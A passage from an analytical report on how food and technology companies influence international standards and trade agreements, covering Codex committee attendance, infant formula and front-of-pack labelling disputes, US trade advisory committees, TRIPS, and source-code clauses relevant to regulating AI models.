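If Codex standards carry more legal weight, governments and firms have more reason to attend committee meetings. Klotz tested this using participant lists from the reports of more than 850 committee meetings between 1963 and 2015. Yearly average attendance rose sharply after 1995.

| Yearly average | Before 1995 | After 1995 |
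|---|---|---|
| States taking part | 74 | 144 |
| Their delegates | 974 | 2,449 |
| Non-governmental organisations taking part | 37 | 76 |
| Their delegates | 103 | 366 |

The non-governmental organisations are observers, and Klotz says the large majority are in practice industry associations. Their representatives rose from about 9% to about 13% of all attendees. In the committee on pesticide residues, one association of agrochemical manufacturers sent an average of ten people to each meeting, more than any government did.

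These figures fit the idea that the WTO raised the stakes, but they don't prove it. The first period includes Codex's early years, when it was small. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* (Thow, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that 44 members attended the inaugural meeting, so part of the rise reflects the organisation's growth. Klotz presents the analysis as preliminary and descriptive, and points out that participation in several committees was already climbing during the trade negotiations that began in 1986. The dataset also counts state delegates without recording their employers, so it can't show whether the number of business delegates rose.

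The little evidence on that point suggests that industry made up a large share of attendees before the WTO existed. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding by Lee that industry made up 47% of those attending the nutrition committee in 1989–1991, and reports a share of 42% for 2009–2019. If the two counts used similar definitions, industry's attendance grew roughly in line with everyone else's.

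### Four counts of industry participants

The four studies that classify individual participants all rely on the lists in Codex meeting reports. Two of them distinguish members of national delegations from observers. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) covers the labelling committee's five meetings from 2016 to 2023, and their 2021 study covers the nutrition committee's five meetings from 2015 to 2019. The other two studies group delegates and observers together. Silva and colleagues analysed eleven sessions of the nutrition committee, and Russ and colleagues covered both committees in 2019 only.

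| Study | Committee and years | Share of what | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boatwright and colleagues, 2024 | Labelling, 2016–2023 | People on national delegations | 16.1% |
| Boatwright and colleagues, 2024 | Labelling, 2016–2023 | Observers | 84.2% or 63.1% |
| Boatwright and colleagues, 2021 | Nutrition, 2015–2019 | People on national delegations | 28.5% |
| Boatwright and colleagues, 2021 | Nutrition, 2015–2019 | Observers | 70.8% |
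| Silva and colleagues | Nutrition, 2009–2019 | All participants | 42% |
| Russ and colleagues | Nutrition, 2019 | All participants | Over 40% |
| Russ and colleagues | Labelling, 2019 | All participants | One third |

The 2024 study gives two figures for observers, 84.2% in its abstract and 63.1% in its results, and does not explain the difference. Leaving out intergovernmental organisations does not account for it, because that would raise the lower figure to about 87%. The 63.1% figure seems more reliable because it adds up to 100% with the shares given for intergovernmental organisations (27.8%) and civil society (9.1%).

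The two studies' figures for industry's presence at the nutrition committee, 28.5% and over 40%, describe the same meetings. The first covers only national delegations, while the second also includes observers. Silva and colleagues' yearly totals for 2015–2019 average about 329 people per session. Boatwright and colleagues counted about 221 people on national delegations, 63 of them from industry. That leaves about 108 observers, of whom 70.8%, or about 76, came from industry. In total, about 139 people, or 42%, came from industry.

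The two committees are also hard to compare because one that sets the recipe for baby formula will attract different firms from one that deals with labels in general. The closest measure of business delegates is industry's share of the people on national delegations, which was 16.1% in one committee and 28.5% in the other. Civil society groups had about 1% in both.

Industry's share of delegates also varied widely between countries. In the nutrition committee, Boatwright and colleagues found at least four delegations in which the only delegate came from the food industry. They also report that 74 countries sent delegations in which industry held at least half the places. Only 68 delegations attended a typical meeting, so the 74 must be a total over the five years, or about 15 delegations a meeting. By contrast, South Africa, Belgium, Sweden and the European Union attended all eleven sessions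 that Silva and colleagues studied without bringing anyone from the private sector.

Silva and colleagues' country averages need care because they leave out the years in which a country brought nobody from business. Sudan averages 100% in their table, but its delegation came from the private sector at only one of the ten sessions it attended. Similarly, their statement that the private sector was present in 81% of the most regular delegations means that 30 of 37 countries brought someone from business at least once in eleven years.

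Undisclosed employers are a problem here, as they are at the climate talks. At the nutrition committee's 2019 session, Vietnam listed 11 of its 21 delegates without an organisation. Boatwright and colleagues searched for them online and identified five as industry staff, which brought the industry total to 12, or 57% of the delegation. Five others remained unidentified, so the share could be as high as 81%. Silva and colleagues put industry's share of the same delegation at 35%.

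People also move between categories. One Russian delegate represented a business federation in 2016 and the government from 2017 to 2019. The lists for those later years would not show that the official came from industry.

### The follow-up formula standard

Follow-up formula is a milk product for children who are past the infant formula stage. Codex adopted its first standard for it in 1987, and New Zealand proposed a review in 2010. The committee eventually decided on one standard with two sections, for older infants (6 to 12 months) and for young children (12 to 36 months). New Zealand and France, both major producers and exporters of formula, were two of the three co-chairs of the review. International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), a federation of 22 associations that all have Nestlé as a member, was the main industry voice and took part as an observer.

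The fiercest argument was over cross-promotion, the practice of giving a company's products similar names and packaging so that an advertisement for toddler milk also promotes its infant formula. The WHO had issued guidance against this in 2016. Health groups and many poorer countries wanted the standard to prohibit cross-promotion explicitly. ISDI, Argentina, New Zealand and the European Union objected that an explicit ban would make the standard too prescriptive. The United States argued that Codex had no definition of the term and that a ban could create barriers to trade.

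In 2019 the labelling committee agreed that Codex lacked a clear definition of "cross-promotion", and Australia suggested other wording. Eleven delegations that had supported the ban, including Burkina Faso, Mali and Norway, then accepted the removal of the term as a compromise. The agreed text doesn't mention cross-promotion, but for older infants' formula it still prohibits images, text, statements and numbers that have that effect. Industry succeeded in removing a term that would have tied the standard to WHO policy, but much of the practical restriction remained.

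The firms disagreed with one another about protein. The 1987 standard allowed 3.0 to 5.5 grams per 100 kilocalories, which later research found too high. ISDI argued for a minimum of 1.65 grams, while the dairy producers' federation wanted a high maximum. Governments including New Zealand, Thailand and the United States supported the federation. Kenya and Tanzania feared that a low minimum would worsen malnutrition where families water formula down. The committee gave neither industry group the number it wanted, settling on a minimum of 1.8 grams and, for older infants, a maximum of 3.0.

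ISDI also asked for a change to a footnote on formulas with less protein than the normal minimum. It wanted these products to be "scientifically substantiated" instead of "clinically evaluated", and Vietnam and Malaysia agreed. The change could have let manufacturers rely on research they had paid for, without a clinical trial. One industry argument for the change was that developing countries rarely conduct such trials. The committee kept the requirement for clinical evaluation and made national or regional authorities responsible for it.

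The clearest documentary evidence concerns the clause on sugar. Six governments and one industry body cited a report by an international expert group when they proposed a limit of 14 grams of carbohydrate per 100 kilocalories for young children's products. Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other formula companies had helped fund that report. Australia and New Zealand also wanted to delete a sentence that prohibited adding sucrose and fructose, and the United States said it knew of no scientific basis for excluding them. By the end of 2019 the committee had agreed on a limit of 12.5 grams, kept the ban on both sugars and allowed no more than 2.5 grams of carbohydrates other than lactose. The standard for older infants was looser, allowing up to 14 grams of carbohydrate and the use of sucrose and fructose "if needed".

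The citations show that several governments used industry-funded work in the negotiation. They don't show that the report changed those governments' minds, because a government that already wanted a higher limit would cite any evidence that supported one. The committee also did not adopt the report's position on the most disputed products.

Another dispute concerned whether products for young children count as breast-milk substitutes, which affects how far a country can restrict their marketing without risking a dispute at the WTO. ISDI, the United States, the European Union and a dozen other governments said they do not. Health advocates won a footnote recording that some countries regulate the products as breast-milk substitutes, although the United States objected to it. The law firm Keller and Heckman reported that the committee completed the preamble and the last pending issue at its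 43rd session, closing what the firm called a 15-year loop.

### The front-of-pack labelling guidelines

By the mid-2010s several governments had introduced simple nutrition labels for the front of packets. The best known are Chile's black "stop signs", which warn that a product is high in sugar, salt or fat. In 2016 Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay gave the Codex labelling committee a paper on the trade problems that differing national labels could cause. A federation of consumer groups proposed its own global standard. Costa Rica and New Zealand led the working group. The Codex commission formally approved the work in July 2018 and adopted the guidelines in 2021.

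The early stages worried public-health researchers. The first working group included 14 organisations representing the food industry and four representing consumers or public health. At the committee's meeting in May 2019, Thow and colleagues counted nine people from Coca-Cola, five of them on the delegations of Australia, Mexico, India, Argentina and Chile.

Industry objected mainly to warnings. The Institute of Food Technologists, an observer, wanted labels to give constructive help and avoid alarm, and several trade associations wanted them to show a food's good features as well as its bad ones. The European Union, 13 countries and six observers rejected stand-alone warnings such as "high in sugar". Others, including Chile, Canada and Peru, took the public-health side. The adopted text neither recommends warning labels nor rules them out. It defines front-of-pack labels broadly enough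 to cover information on a food's overall value, on particular nutrients, or both.

A second argument was about a principle that labels should be "objective and non-discriminatory". The international dairy federation had asked for non-discriminatory guidelines in 2017, as had the trade association FoodDrinkEurope in 2019, and the European Union and its member states proposed the principle in the final round. But the associations had presented their request as a way of aligning Codex with existing EU rules, so industry may well have taken the phrase from the EU rather than the other way around.

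The committee rejected the principle. *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* (Shats, Berasi and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the chair's reasons was that other Codex texts neither used nor defined "non-discriminatory". This counted against a term that industry liked, but a missing definition had also helped industry to get rid of "cross-promotion" two years earlier.

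Industry also lost on whether labels should be voluntary, since the guidelines allow both voluntary and mandatory labels, in line with national law. Earlier drafts had called for "collaboration" with interested parties, including the private sector, in designing labels. Under the final text, governments should lead and develop the labels in "consultation" with these parties. Health groups had wanted explicit safeguards against conflicts of interest but got only the chair's explanation that the new wording leaves room for such safeguards.

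ISDI had argued that front-of-pack labels would discriminate unfairly against special dietary foods, and the guidelines exclude infant formula, follow-up formula and foods for special medical purposes. This was not clearly an industry win, because two organisations that campaign for breastfeeding also wanted formula kept out. They feared that companies would use favourable labels to advertise it. The committee let each country decide how to treat other special foods, such as sports drinks.

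Researchers disagree about the result. Boatwright and colleagues conclude that arguments from rich countries, non-health ministries and companies had a disproportionate influence on the guidelines. Shats and colleagues call the same guidelines an important victory for public health, because they leave governments free to choose strong labels and to defend them at the WTO. Shats and colleagues' reading fits the adopted clauses better. Boatwright and colleagues mainly analysed participants' arguments, and they acknowledge that the link between their findings and the final text may appear unclear. The more favourable reading also warrants some caution, because Shats worked for UNICEF, which had taken part as an observer, and two co-authors had earlier urged health groups to get involved.

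### Do governments decide alone?

Codex's defenders point out that only governments make decisions under its rules. Between July 2017 and April 2018, Thow and colleagues asked 28 people who knew the labelling talks about industry's influence. Nine worked for international organisations, seven for health and consumer groups, and six for universities. The other six were national Codex officials. The public-health interviewees described industry's places on delegations as highly influential, while the national officials said industry representatives did not influence decisions.

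Neither answer is strong evidence, because health campaigners who want industry excluded have a reason to stress its power, and officials who invited it have a reason to play it down. Everyone the study approached from industry declined to be interviewed or did not reply, so it has no first-hand account of what companies thought they were achieving. The interviews also ended more than three years before the committee agreed on the final text.

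The claim that governments alone decide is clearly weak when a delegation's only member comes from a food company. For larger delegations, its strength depends on how the country prepares its position beforehand. Several interviewees said that ministries of agriculture or trade, where companies have good contacts, usually handle Codex work, and that national committees on standards often include industry. Even when a government official reads out the position, we can't assume that the government alone wrote it.

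The other defence is that industry knows things that officials don't. According to *Who influences nutrition policy space using international trade and investment agreements?* (2021), governments regularly invite private-sector people onto their delegations as technical advisers. Manufacturers know, for example, how a recipe affects shelf life and which laboratory tests are practical. The attendance records offer some support for this. Silva and colleagues found that three of the five private-sector participants who attended all eleven of the nutrition committee's sessions from 2009 to 2019 worked for companies that supply vitamins and other ingredients or make food-testing equipment.

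But such suppliers also sell to formula makers, so they have an interest in which ingredients the standard allows. If governments chose delegates for their information, we would also expect them to seat experts with rival interests. They did seat rival industries to some extent, as the quarrel between dairy producers and other manufacturers shows. But they hardly ever seated health or consumer groups, which know at least as much as industry does about how parents misread formula labels.

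Thow and colleagues distinguish warning labels from the technical questions of food safety and composition around which industry's role in Codex developed. On those technical questions, firms have valuable data and usually no wish to sell contaminated food. Warning labels are meant to make people buy less of a product, so a company's commercial interest conflicts directly with their purpose, and the relevant expertise is mostly in public health. By this reasoning, a business delegate has a stronger claim to a seat when the committee is discussing how to measure protein than how to advertise formula.

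### Presence, positions and text

The studies establish that industry representatives sat on government delegations. A table by Boatwright and colleagues groups delegations by their arguments on formula labelling and notes whether each included anyone from industry, so it can be used to check whether industry presence was associated with particular positions.

| Delegations in the labelling dispute | Commercial side | Public-health side |
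|---|---|---|
| At least one industry delegate | 15 | 6 |
| No industry delegate | 8 | 12 |

Of the delegations with an industry member, 71% took the commercial side, compared with 40% of those without one. These figures exclude Nepal and Tanzania, which the study lists only as having civil society delegates. If industry membership and position were unrelated, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in 16.

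Even if the gap is real, the selection problem makes it hard to interpret. New Zealand, France, Australia and the United States export formula or milk powder, which gives them a reason both to invite dairy companies and to oppose marketing restrictions. The researchers also classified a delegation as commercial when its arguments favoured trade or industry growth, regardless of whether it had been in contact with a company. Delegations changed from year to year, so the industry member may not have been there when the government made its comment.

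In individual cases, having industry representatives on a delegation did not always match a pro-industry position. Egypt's delegation included people from Nestlé, PepsiCo and Coca-Cola, and Egypt supported lower protein levels, which would have left more room for sugar. But Kenya complained about cross-promotion in 2017 while it had industry representatives on its delegation, and Chile defended warning labels even though Coca-Cola had someone on its delegation in 2019. The European Union brought nobody from industry to the nutrition committee, yet it sided with industry on cross-promotion and on whether toddler milks are breast-milk substitutes.

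The best-documented changes of position in the formula talks happened in 2019, when the eleven delegations gave up the term "cross-promotion". Two of them, Burkina Faso and Mali, had only government officials on their teams, so a business delegate of their own cannot have persuaded them. Boatwright and colleagues could not tell whether the delegations were responding to the labelling committee's view, Australia's proposal or pressure from someone else.

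Industry had mixed success on the disputed clauses of the agreed texts. It got "cross-promotion" removed, secured looser sugar rules for older infants and avoided an endorsement of warning labels. It failed to get its preferred protein limits, the weaker footnote, added sugars in toddler products, a non-discrimination principle or purely voluntary labels. This record is hard to reconcile with the view that companies dictate Codex standards. It doesn't rule out a more modest influence, in which industry and sympathetic governments delay a text for years and soften the clauses they can't remove.

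Disputed clauses are also a biased sample. Researchers chose them because governments and observers argued about them in public, so the sample would miss a company that got its wording into the first draft unopposed. Researchers would have to look for that kind of influence in the electronic working groups and the national consultations that preceded them. The federation of consumer groups complained that many government nutrition specialists had stayed away from the 2016 labelling meeting because almost nothing on the agenda concerned health. The new work on front-of-pack labels came up at that meeting under "Other Business and Future Work".

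## Evidence from trade negotiations

At Codex, outsiders can read many of the comments on a draft but often cannot see how a government prepared its position at home. American law, by contrast, sets out in detail how companies advise the government on trade policy, but most of what these cleared advisers write about a draft stays confidential. The advisers are normally not in the negotiating room, so they can change an agreement only by changing what their own government asks for.

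### How the American advisory system works

Congress created the advisory committee system in the Trade Act of 1974, after companies complained that officials had consulted them too little and too haphazardly in earlier talks. Congress hoped an agreement would be easier to approve if affected groups had followed it from the start, according to *International Trade* (2002), a review by its audit office, the GAO. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR), which leads American trade negotiations, runs the system with other departments. USTR says the system now has 26 committees and about 700 advisers.

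The top committee, the Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations, advises on overall policy. The president appoints up to 45 members, who by law must include labour, consumer and environmental representatives as well as business ones. A middle tier covers broad subjects such as labour and the environment. Technical committees do the detailed work, and fifteen of them are Industry Trade Advisory Committees (ITACs). According to the International Trade Administration's *Industry Trade Advisory Center*, more than 300 executives sit on the ITACs, or a little over 20 per committee.

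The Secretary of Commerce and the Trade Representative jointly appoint ITAC members, normally for four years. USTR (2026) capped each committee at 50 members in its call for applications for the 2026–2030 term. Applicants must be US citizens who represent an American company or organisation, and may not be registered as foreign agents. Unions and non-profit groups can apply. Members are unpaid and cover their own travel, which favours organisations that can afford to send someone to Washington.

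The two officials choose members partly for their knowledge of the industry, but the first criterion on USTR's list is the ability to represent the sponsor's interests. The U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR's *Industry Trade Advisory Committees Operations Manual* (2018) called knowledge and expertise "a secondary consideration". This suggests that the information account does not fully explain who gets a seat. The 2026 call added a political criterion, the ability to contribute to the administration's "America First Trade Policy".

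Advisers may read a great deal of confidential information. The manual's examples include negotiating strategy, bargaining positions, fall-back offers and estimates of each side's leverage. Advisers could read classified papers only on government premises, but officials could send them other sensitive documents. Advisers could also consult colleagues who had no clearance, provided they asked only general or hypothetical questions. In 2018 every adviser needed a security clearance at the Secret level. For the current term, USTR requires a signed non-disclosure agreement and a less demanding background check, the one for a "moderate risk" position of public trust.

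The U.S. Code requires the government to keep consulting the committees during negotiations. USTR need not follow a committee's advice, but it must tell the committee when it departs significantly from that advice. A head of delegation may also take advisers to international meetings, but they may not speak or negotiate for the United States. A cleared adviser who attends this way also becomes a business delegate, so an investigator needs to check the lists of both advisers and delegates.

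When the president notifies Congress that he intends to enter into an agreement under the procedure for trade deals, each affected committee has 30 days to report to him, Congress and USTR. An ITAC must give its opinion on whether the agreement provides "equity and reciprocity" for its sector. Under the 2018 manual, officials play no part in writing these reports. The reports are useful evidence of what an industry thought of the result. ITAC 8, an earlier committee on information technology and electronic commerce, applauded USTR's treatment of "digital products" in its report on the agreement with Peru. That shows the industry was satisfied with the provisions, but it doesn't show whether companies helped to obtain them.

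### The Digital Economy committee

The Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Digital Economy (ITAC 6) now covers software, online services and digital trade. The U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR's *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Digital Economy*, filed on July 16, 2026, directs it to give detailed policy and technical advice on trade barriers, negotiations and how existing agreements work in practice. Subcommittees may do some of the work, but they must report to the full committee and may not advise the government directly.

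Under the charter, ITAC members are not "special government employees", a term for outsiders who work for the government part-time or temporarily and give it their independent judgement. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to special government employees because a financial stake could distort that judgement. An ITAC member speaks for a sponsor, and everyone present is supposed to know it. The 2018 manual therefore treats members as exempt from those conflict rules, although some laws on public officials may still apply to them. Under the manual, members should not use their seats for their own professional or financial benefit, but they may argue for what would benefit their company.

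This arrangement is reasonable if the other members, and the officials listening, can discount what a company says about its own products. It works less well if everyone on the committee has a similar stake. It also depends on disclosure. A consultant or lawyer who applied under the 2018 rules had to identify clients with an interest in the committee's work, but the public membership list named only the organisation they formally represented. Other committee members could see the remaining clients only in aggregated form.

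The ITAC 6 charter does not name the committee's members, so it does not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI developer has a seat. USTR's *Trade and Environment Policy Advisory Committee (TEPAC)* lists the names and organisations of that committee's members for 2026–2030, and an investigator would need the same information for ITAC 6. Employers announce some ITAC appointments. MarineLink's *Wing Group CEO Andrew Branagh Joins U.S. Department of Commerce Trade Advisory* reported one such appointment, to the small-business committee, which took effect the day the ITAC 6 charter was filed. An older roster of ITAC 8 listed a chairman from IBM and vice-chairs from two technology trade associations.

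### What advisers contributed, according to GAO

GAO looked at the US trade advisory system in 2002, when it had about 735 advisers. GAO surveyed 720 of them, received 515 replies, and held 168 interviews. Of the 27 USTR negotiators it interviewed, 18 said they had received useful advice.

The most specific example comes from the talks on a free trade agreement with Chile. Members of an industry committee complained that the government had put the draft in the reading room at the last minute before a holiday. Eight to ten of them, mostly lawyers, then reviewed it line by line and proposed numerous changes, which American negotiators put to the Chileans. This is good evidence that advisers changed what the United States asked for, but GAO does not say which changes Chile accepted, so the example does not show whether advisers changed the agreement.

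In another case, a USTR negotiator credited a committee with helping to develop the American position on how to define "international standards" under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, and to win other countries' support for it. This goes further than the Chile example, but it is one official's recollection, and GAO did not compare drafts to test it.

Many advisers thought that officials consulted them too late. Only 25% of those who replied said that the government scheduled consultations to a great or very great extent so that negotiators could use the advice, while 30% said it did so to little or some extent, or not at all. Several described negotiators turning up with a finished text and asking what the committee thought of it. More than a third said that officials did not tell them about significant departures from their advice, as the law requires, and just 39% were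 satisfied with the government's response to what they had said. (GAO did not treat the replies as representative of all advisers, because response rates differed between committees.)

The top committee could be less involved in the details than the technical committees. It did not meet for more than 16 months in 2000 and 2001, and during that time the government completed a trade agreement with Jordan. This was the first US trade agreement to include labour and environmental provisions in its main text, a policy choice one would expect the top committee to discuss. Committee members' staff could attend briefings, but the government did not formally consult the committee itself.

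Labour and environmental groups told GAO that they felt marginalised. They had seats on relatively few committees and struggled to have their views seriously considered. Business advisers complained mostly about how well their existing access worked, while labour and environmental groups were often still trying to gain access.

Anyone tracing a clause through this system will find gaps in the record. In fiscal years 1999 to 2001, about 80% of formal committee meetings were closed to the public. Officials also asked for advice by fax, email and telephone, and advisers usually replied directly to that official, with no central record of the replies. An adviser's most effective contribution may therefore appear only on a marked-up page in one negotiator's files.

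### Who holds the seats

The American Economic Liberties Project's *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System, Gain Access to Trade-Pact Texts* (2023) counted 479 advisers across 27 committees in March 2023. The group, which campaigns against corporate concentration, classified 401 of them (84%) as representing business, including small firms and farm promotion boards. Large corporations and corporate trade associations accounted for 69% of all advisers. The group also found 23 unions in the system, the main participants from outside business.

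The business share is high partly because Congress provided for committees to represent particular industries. The figures for the technology sector are more telling because digital trade rules affect privacy and competition as well as exports. Of the 16 advisers associated with the sector, 14 represented corporate interests, including Amazon, Google and Oracle, and none came from a union, consumer or civil-rights background. People harmed by a bad rule therefore had no one among the 16 to review the draft on their behalf.

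The American Economic Liberties Project also pointed out that private advisers could read texts through a website, while members of Congress had to visit a secure room. In 2002, advisers had complained to GAO that they could read confidential papers only in Washington. The government seems to have fixed this problem for advisers but not for legislators.

In August 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told critics of the system that business did not dominate it. Its main evidence was that only a small minority of the top committee's 14 members came from business and agriculture. But the American Economic Liberties Project had already reported that most of that committee's members did not represent corporations, and had criticised the other committees. The Chamber defended the ITACs by saying that they bring together large and small companies from different parts of each industry. This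 addresses a complaint that big firms crowd out small ones, but not the complaint that consumers and workers are missing.

The Chamber made a stronger argument when it said that negotiators need specialist knowledge. Its example was the brassiere, which has so many parts that most recent American trade agreements contain a special rule for deciding which country it comes from. A manufacturer can tell an official whether such a rule would work. Software companies can similarly explain what source code contains and how a regulator might keep it safe. But their technical knowledge does not make them neutral on whether the regulator should be able to demand the code.

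### What the quantitative studies measure

Economists and political scientists have studied business influence on trade policy with much larger datasets than anyone has assembled for the ITACs. Most of these studies use lobbying reports, because American law requires firms to file them. These reports show that a firm tried to influence the government, but not whether it saw a confidential draft.

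Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti (2022), in *Lobbying for Globalization*, collected firms' lobbying reports that named bills to ratify American free trade agreements, and recorded whether each firm supported or opposed ratification. In more than 99% of cases, the firm supported it. Firms that lobbied were larger than other firms and more likely to export, import or own foreign subsidiaries. A given firm spent more on lobbying when it stood to gain more from an agreement and when Congress seemed more hostile to it.

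That result concerns the choice between an agreement and no agreement. Under the fast-track procedure that applied to these deals, Congress could approve or reject the signed text but could not amend it, so lobbying at that stage could not change a clause. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues also searched by keyword for lobbying during the negotiations and again found overwhelming support, but we can't tell which clauses a firm wanted from its support for an agreement. Heavy lobbying also doesn't guarantee success. In 2016, 276 firms filed 1,041 reports in support of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, but the United States never ratified it.

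Park and Stone's draft paper, *Firms Lobbying for Preferential Trade*, comes closest to studying advisory access. It covers 24 trade agreements that the United States proposed, and firms that appeared in the Fortune Global 500 between 1992 and 2018. Executives of 39 of these firms sat on the top advisory committee at some point. Park and Stone use difference-in-differences to compare the change in those firms' lobbying when talks began with the change among similar firms that had no seat. They matched firms on their exposure to negotiations over the previous four years, and gave more weight to comparison firms with a similar size ranking and record of American acquisitions.

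In the year after talks began, firms with a committee seat filed 0.79 more reports of lobbying USTR than the comparison firms, a large difference given that the average was only 0.23 reports. The firms with a seat did not clearly increase their lobbying of Congress. Park and Stone conclude that a seat makes lobbying the negotiators cheaper and more effective. If so, firms use committee seats and ordinary lobbying together.

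A version of the selection problem remains, because a firm that expects a negotiation to matter may both seek a seat and plan to lobby. Firms could also lobby heavily without a seat. American members of the main pharmaceutical association, most of which had no seat on the top committee, filed 1.96 more reports of lobbying USTR than other American firms in the year after talks began.

*Plaintiffs by Proxy* (Ryu and Stone, 2018) stud


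ies a later stage, when one government accuses another of breaking WTO rules. It matches Fortune Global 500 firms to the disputes they had a stake in. Lobbying and campaign contributions made the United States more likely to bring a case, and firms lobbied more once a case had begun. When another country brought a case against the United States, lobbying by the American firms that benefited from the disputed policy delayed a settlement. Delay profits these firms because the policy normally stays in place until the dispute ends.

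Ryu and Stone argue that this pattern does not fit the idea that lobbying works mainly by informing officials. Most of the lobbying was directed at Congress rather than USTR, and cases with more lobbying were no more likely to win before a WTO panel. Both findings are fair evidence against that idea, although the second might also arise because firms lobby hardest over cases that are difficult to win. The study does not directly measure how closely settlements matched what the firms wanted.

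The effect of giving businesses more access should also depend on what those businesses want. Cha and Osgood, in *Firms, Trade Policy, and Special Interest Institutions*, tested this with tariff and trade data covering 19 million combinations of country, product and year. They argued that rules favouring organised interests should raise tariffs where a country's producers struggle against imports and all want protection. Where the largest producers also export or manufacture abroad, the same rules should keep tariffs low or cut them further. Their results were consistent with both predictions. They mention the American advisory committees as one example of such rules, but they measured whether a country bans, caps or freely permits corporate political donations.

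| Study | Measure of business activity or access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues | Lobbying reports | Which firms back an agreement, and how much they spend |
| Park and Stone | Seats on the top advisory committee, among other groups of firms | Lobbying and press coverage |
| Ryu and Stone | Lobbying and campaign contributions | Start and length of WTO disputes |
| Cha and Osgood | Rules on corporate donations | Tariffs |

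Only Park and Stone measure advisory access, and only for the top committee, not the ITACs. None of the four studies examines the wording of an agreement as an outcome. Studying the wording requires following individual clauses.

### The intellectual-property agreement

The usual example of companies writing trade law is the WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which governments negotiated between 1986 and 1994. It requires WTO members to protect patents, copyright and trademarks to a minimum standard, and those that don't can face a trade dispute. Before TRIPS, many developing countries did not grant patents on medicines.

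Park and Stone, drawing on histories by Susan Sell and by Peter Drahos and John Braithwaite, go as far as to say that Pfizer and IBM designed the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property. Edmund Pratt, Pfizer's chief executive, chaired the top US trade advisory committee in the 1980s and led the push for the agreement. In 1986 he and IBM's chairman, John Opel, helped set up the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of about a dozen large American companies. Its members persuaded business federations in Europe and Japan to press their own governments for an agreement. In 1988 the three groups published a joint proposal, well before governments had settled on a text.

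This is stronger evidence than a seat on a committee because the companies put their demands in writing early, several governments then took up similar positions, and the final agreement contained much of what the companies had asked for. *Private Power, Public Law* (Sell, 2003) reports that the group's own adviser estimated it got 95% of what it wanted. He had good reason to give a high figure, but others can check his claim against the written proposal clause by clause.

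It is harder to say how much Pratt's chairmanship contributed. The American government had its own reasons to want stronger protection abroad, since the country exported a lot of technology, film and medicine. It threatened countries with trade sanctions over weak patent laws, and could offer better access to its market in return for agreement. An advisory seat may have helped Pratt set the government's priorities, but the companies' campaign in Europe and Japan took place outside the American advisory system.

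The companies did not get everything they wanted. Developing countries won long transition periods, and governments kept the power to license a patented product without the owner's consent under certain conditions. The pharmaceutical industry later had a similar experience with the TPP. According to Park and Stone, drug companies had decisive influence over the Obama administration's negotiating positions, then withdrew their support because the final text offered less protection than they had sought. The other governments had not accepted all of the US position.

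### Source code and algorithms

Source code is the human-readable text of a computer program. A government might demand it to look for security flaws, check whether a product breaks the law, or pass it to a local competitor. Software companies fear that their code will be passed to competitors, and American negotiators took up the issue in the TPP, which governments signed in 2016. Article 14.17 barred members from demanding access to source code as a condition for importing, selling or using another member's software. It covered only mass-market software and excluded software for critical infrastructure. The United States left the TPP in 2017, but the remaining countries kept the clause.

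The USMCA, which the United States, Mexico and Canada signed in 2018, went further than the TPP. Its Article 19.16 also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code", and it drops the TPP's limit to mass-market products and its exclusion for critical infrastructure. But it allows a regulator or court to require a company to preserve and hand over code or an algorithm for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan contains a very similar clause.

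How the exception applies to AI depends largely on the word "specific". A regulator that suspects that a particular model violates the law could probably use the exception to inspect it. A rule requiring every developer to submit its code before release, even without a suspected problem, would be easier to challenge because it would make access to the code a general condition for selling the product. The rule's defenders could reply that each review is a specific examination. They could also invoke the USMCA's wider exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health, but they might then have to show that a less restrictive rule would not be enough.

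The exception also lists regulators and courts, but not independent auditors or academic researchers. A government that wants outside experts to examine a foreign company's code would do well to have its regulator demand the code and then appoint the experts under a duty of secrecy.

It is also unclear how the clause applies to a model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training. A modern model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, but they are not source code in the ordinary sense. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. A company could argue that the weights express such a sequence, but a regulator could answer that they are data. The clause is a much smaller obstacle to tests in which the regulator only puts questions to a model and studies its answers, because these would not require access to the source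 code or the weights.

Technology companies had advisers in the system while the United States was negotiating these clauses, and the clauses suit their interests. There is less evidence of who persuaded whom. USTR's published objectives for the USMCA talks, from July 2017, already included a ban on forced disclosure of source code. A company request made after that date could not have given the government the idea, though it might have led to the addition of algorithms to the ban. Showing that advisers were responsible for the addition would require a dated request for it and an earlier American draft without it. If these exist, they are probably among the confidential committee papers.

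### The reversal of 2023 and American policy in 2026

In 2019 the United States proposed a similar ban in WTO talks on electronic commerce. In October 2023 it withdrew support for that proposal and for others on the free movement of data across borders. USTR said that many countries, including the United States, were still examining their policies on data and source code, and that it wanted to leave room for those debates. The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups protested.

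The companies still had access to drafts. Only seven months earlier, 14 of the 16 technology advisers had represented corporate interests. But that access was of limited use once the government no longer wanted the clause. USTR was free to reject its advisers' views, and the officials in charge had come to see the proposal as a possible obstacle to regulation at home. Campaigners and members of Congress who opposed such rules had publicly made the same argument. They may have persuaded USTR, or it may have already agreed with them.

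The American reversal changed a negotiating position but left the source code clauses in existing agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan in force. The leaders of the WTO talks published a text in July 2024 that did not ban demands for source code. The American withdrawal may not be the only reason, because participants had disagreed about the subject for years.

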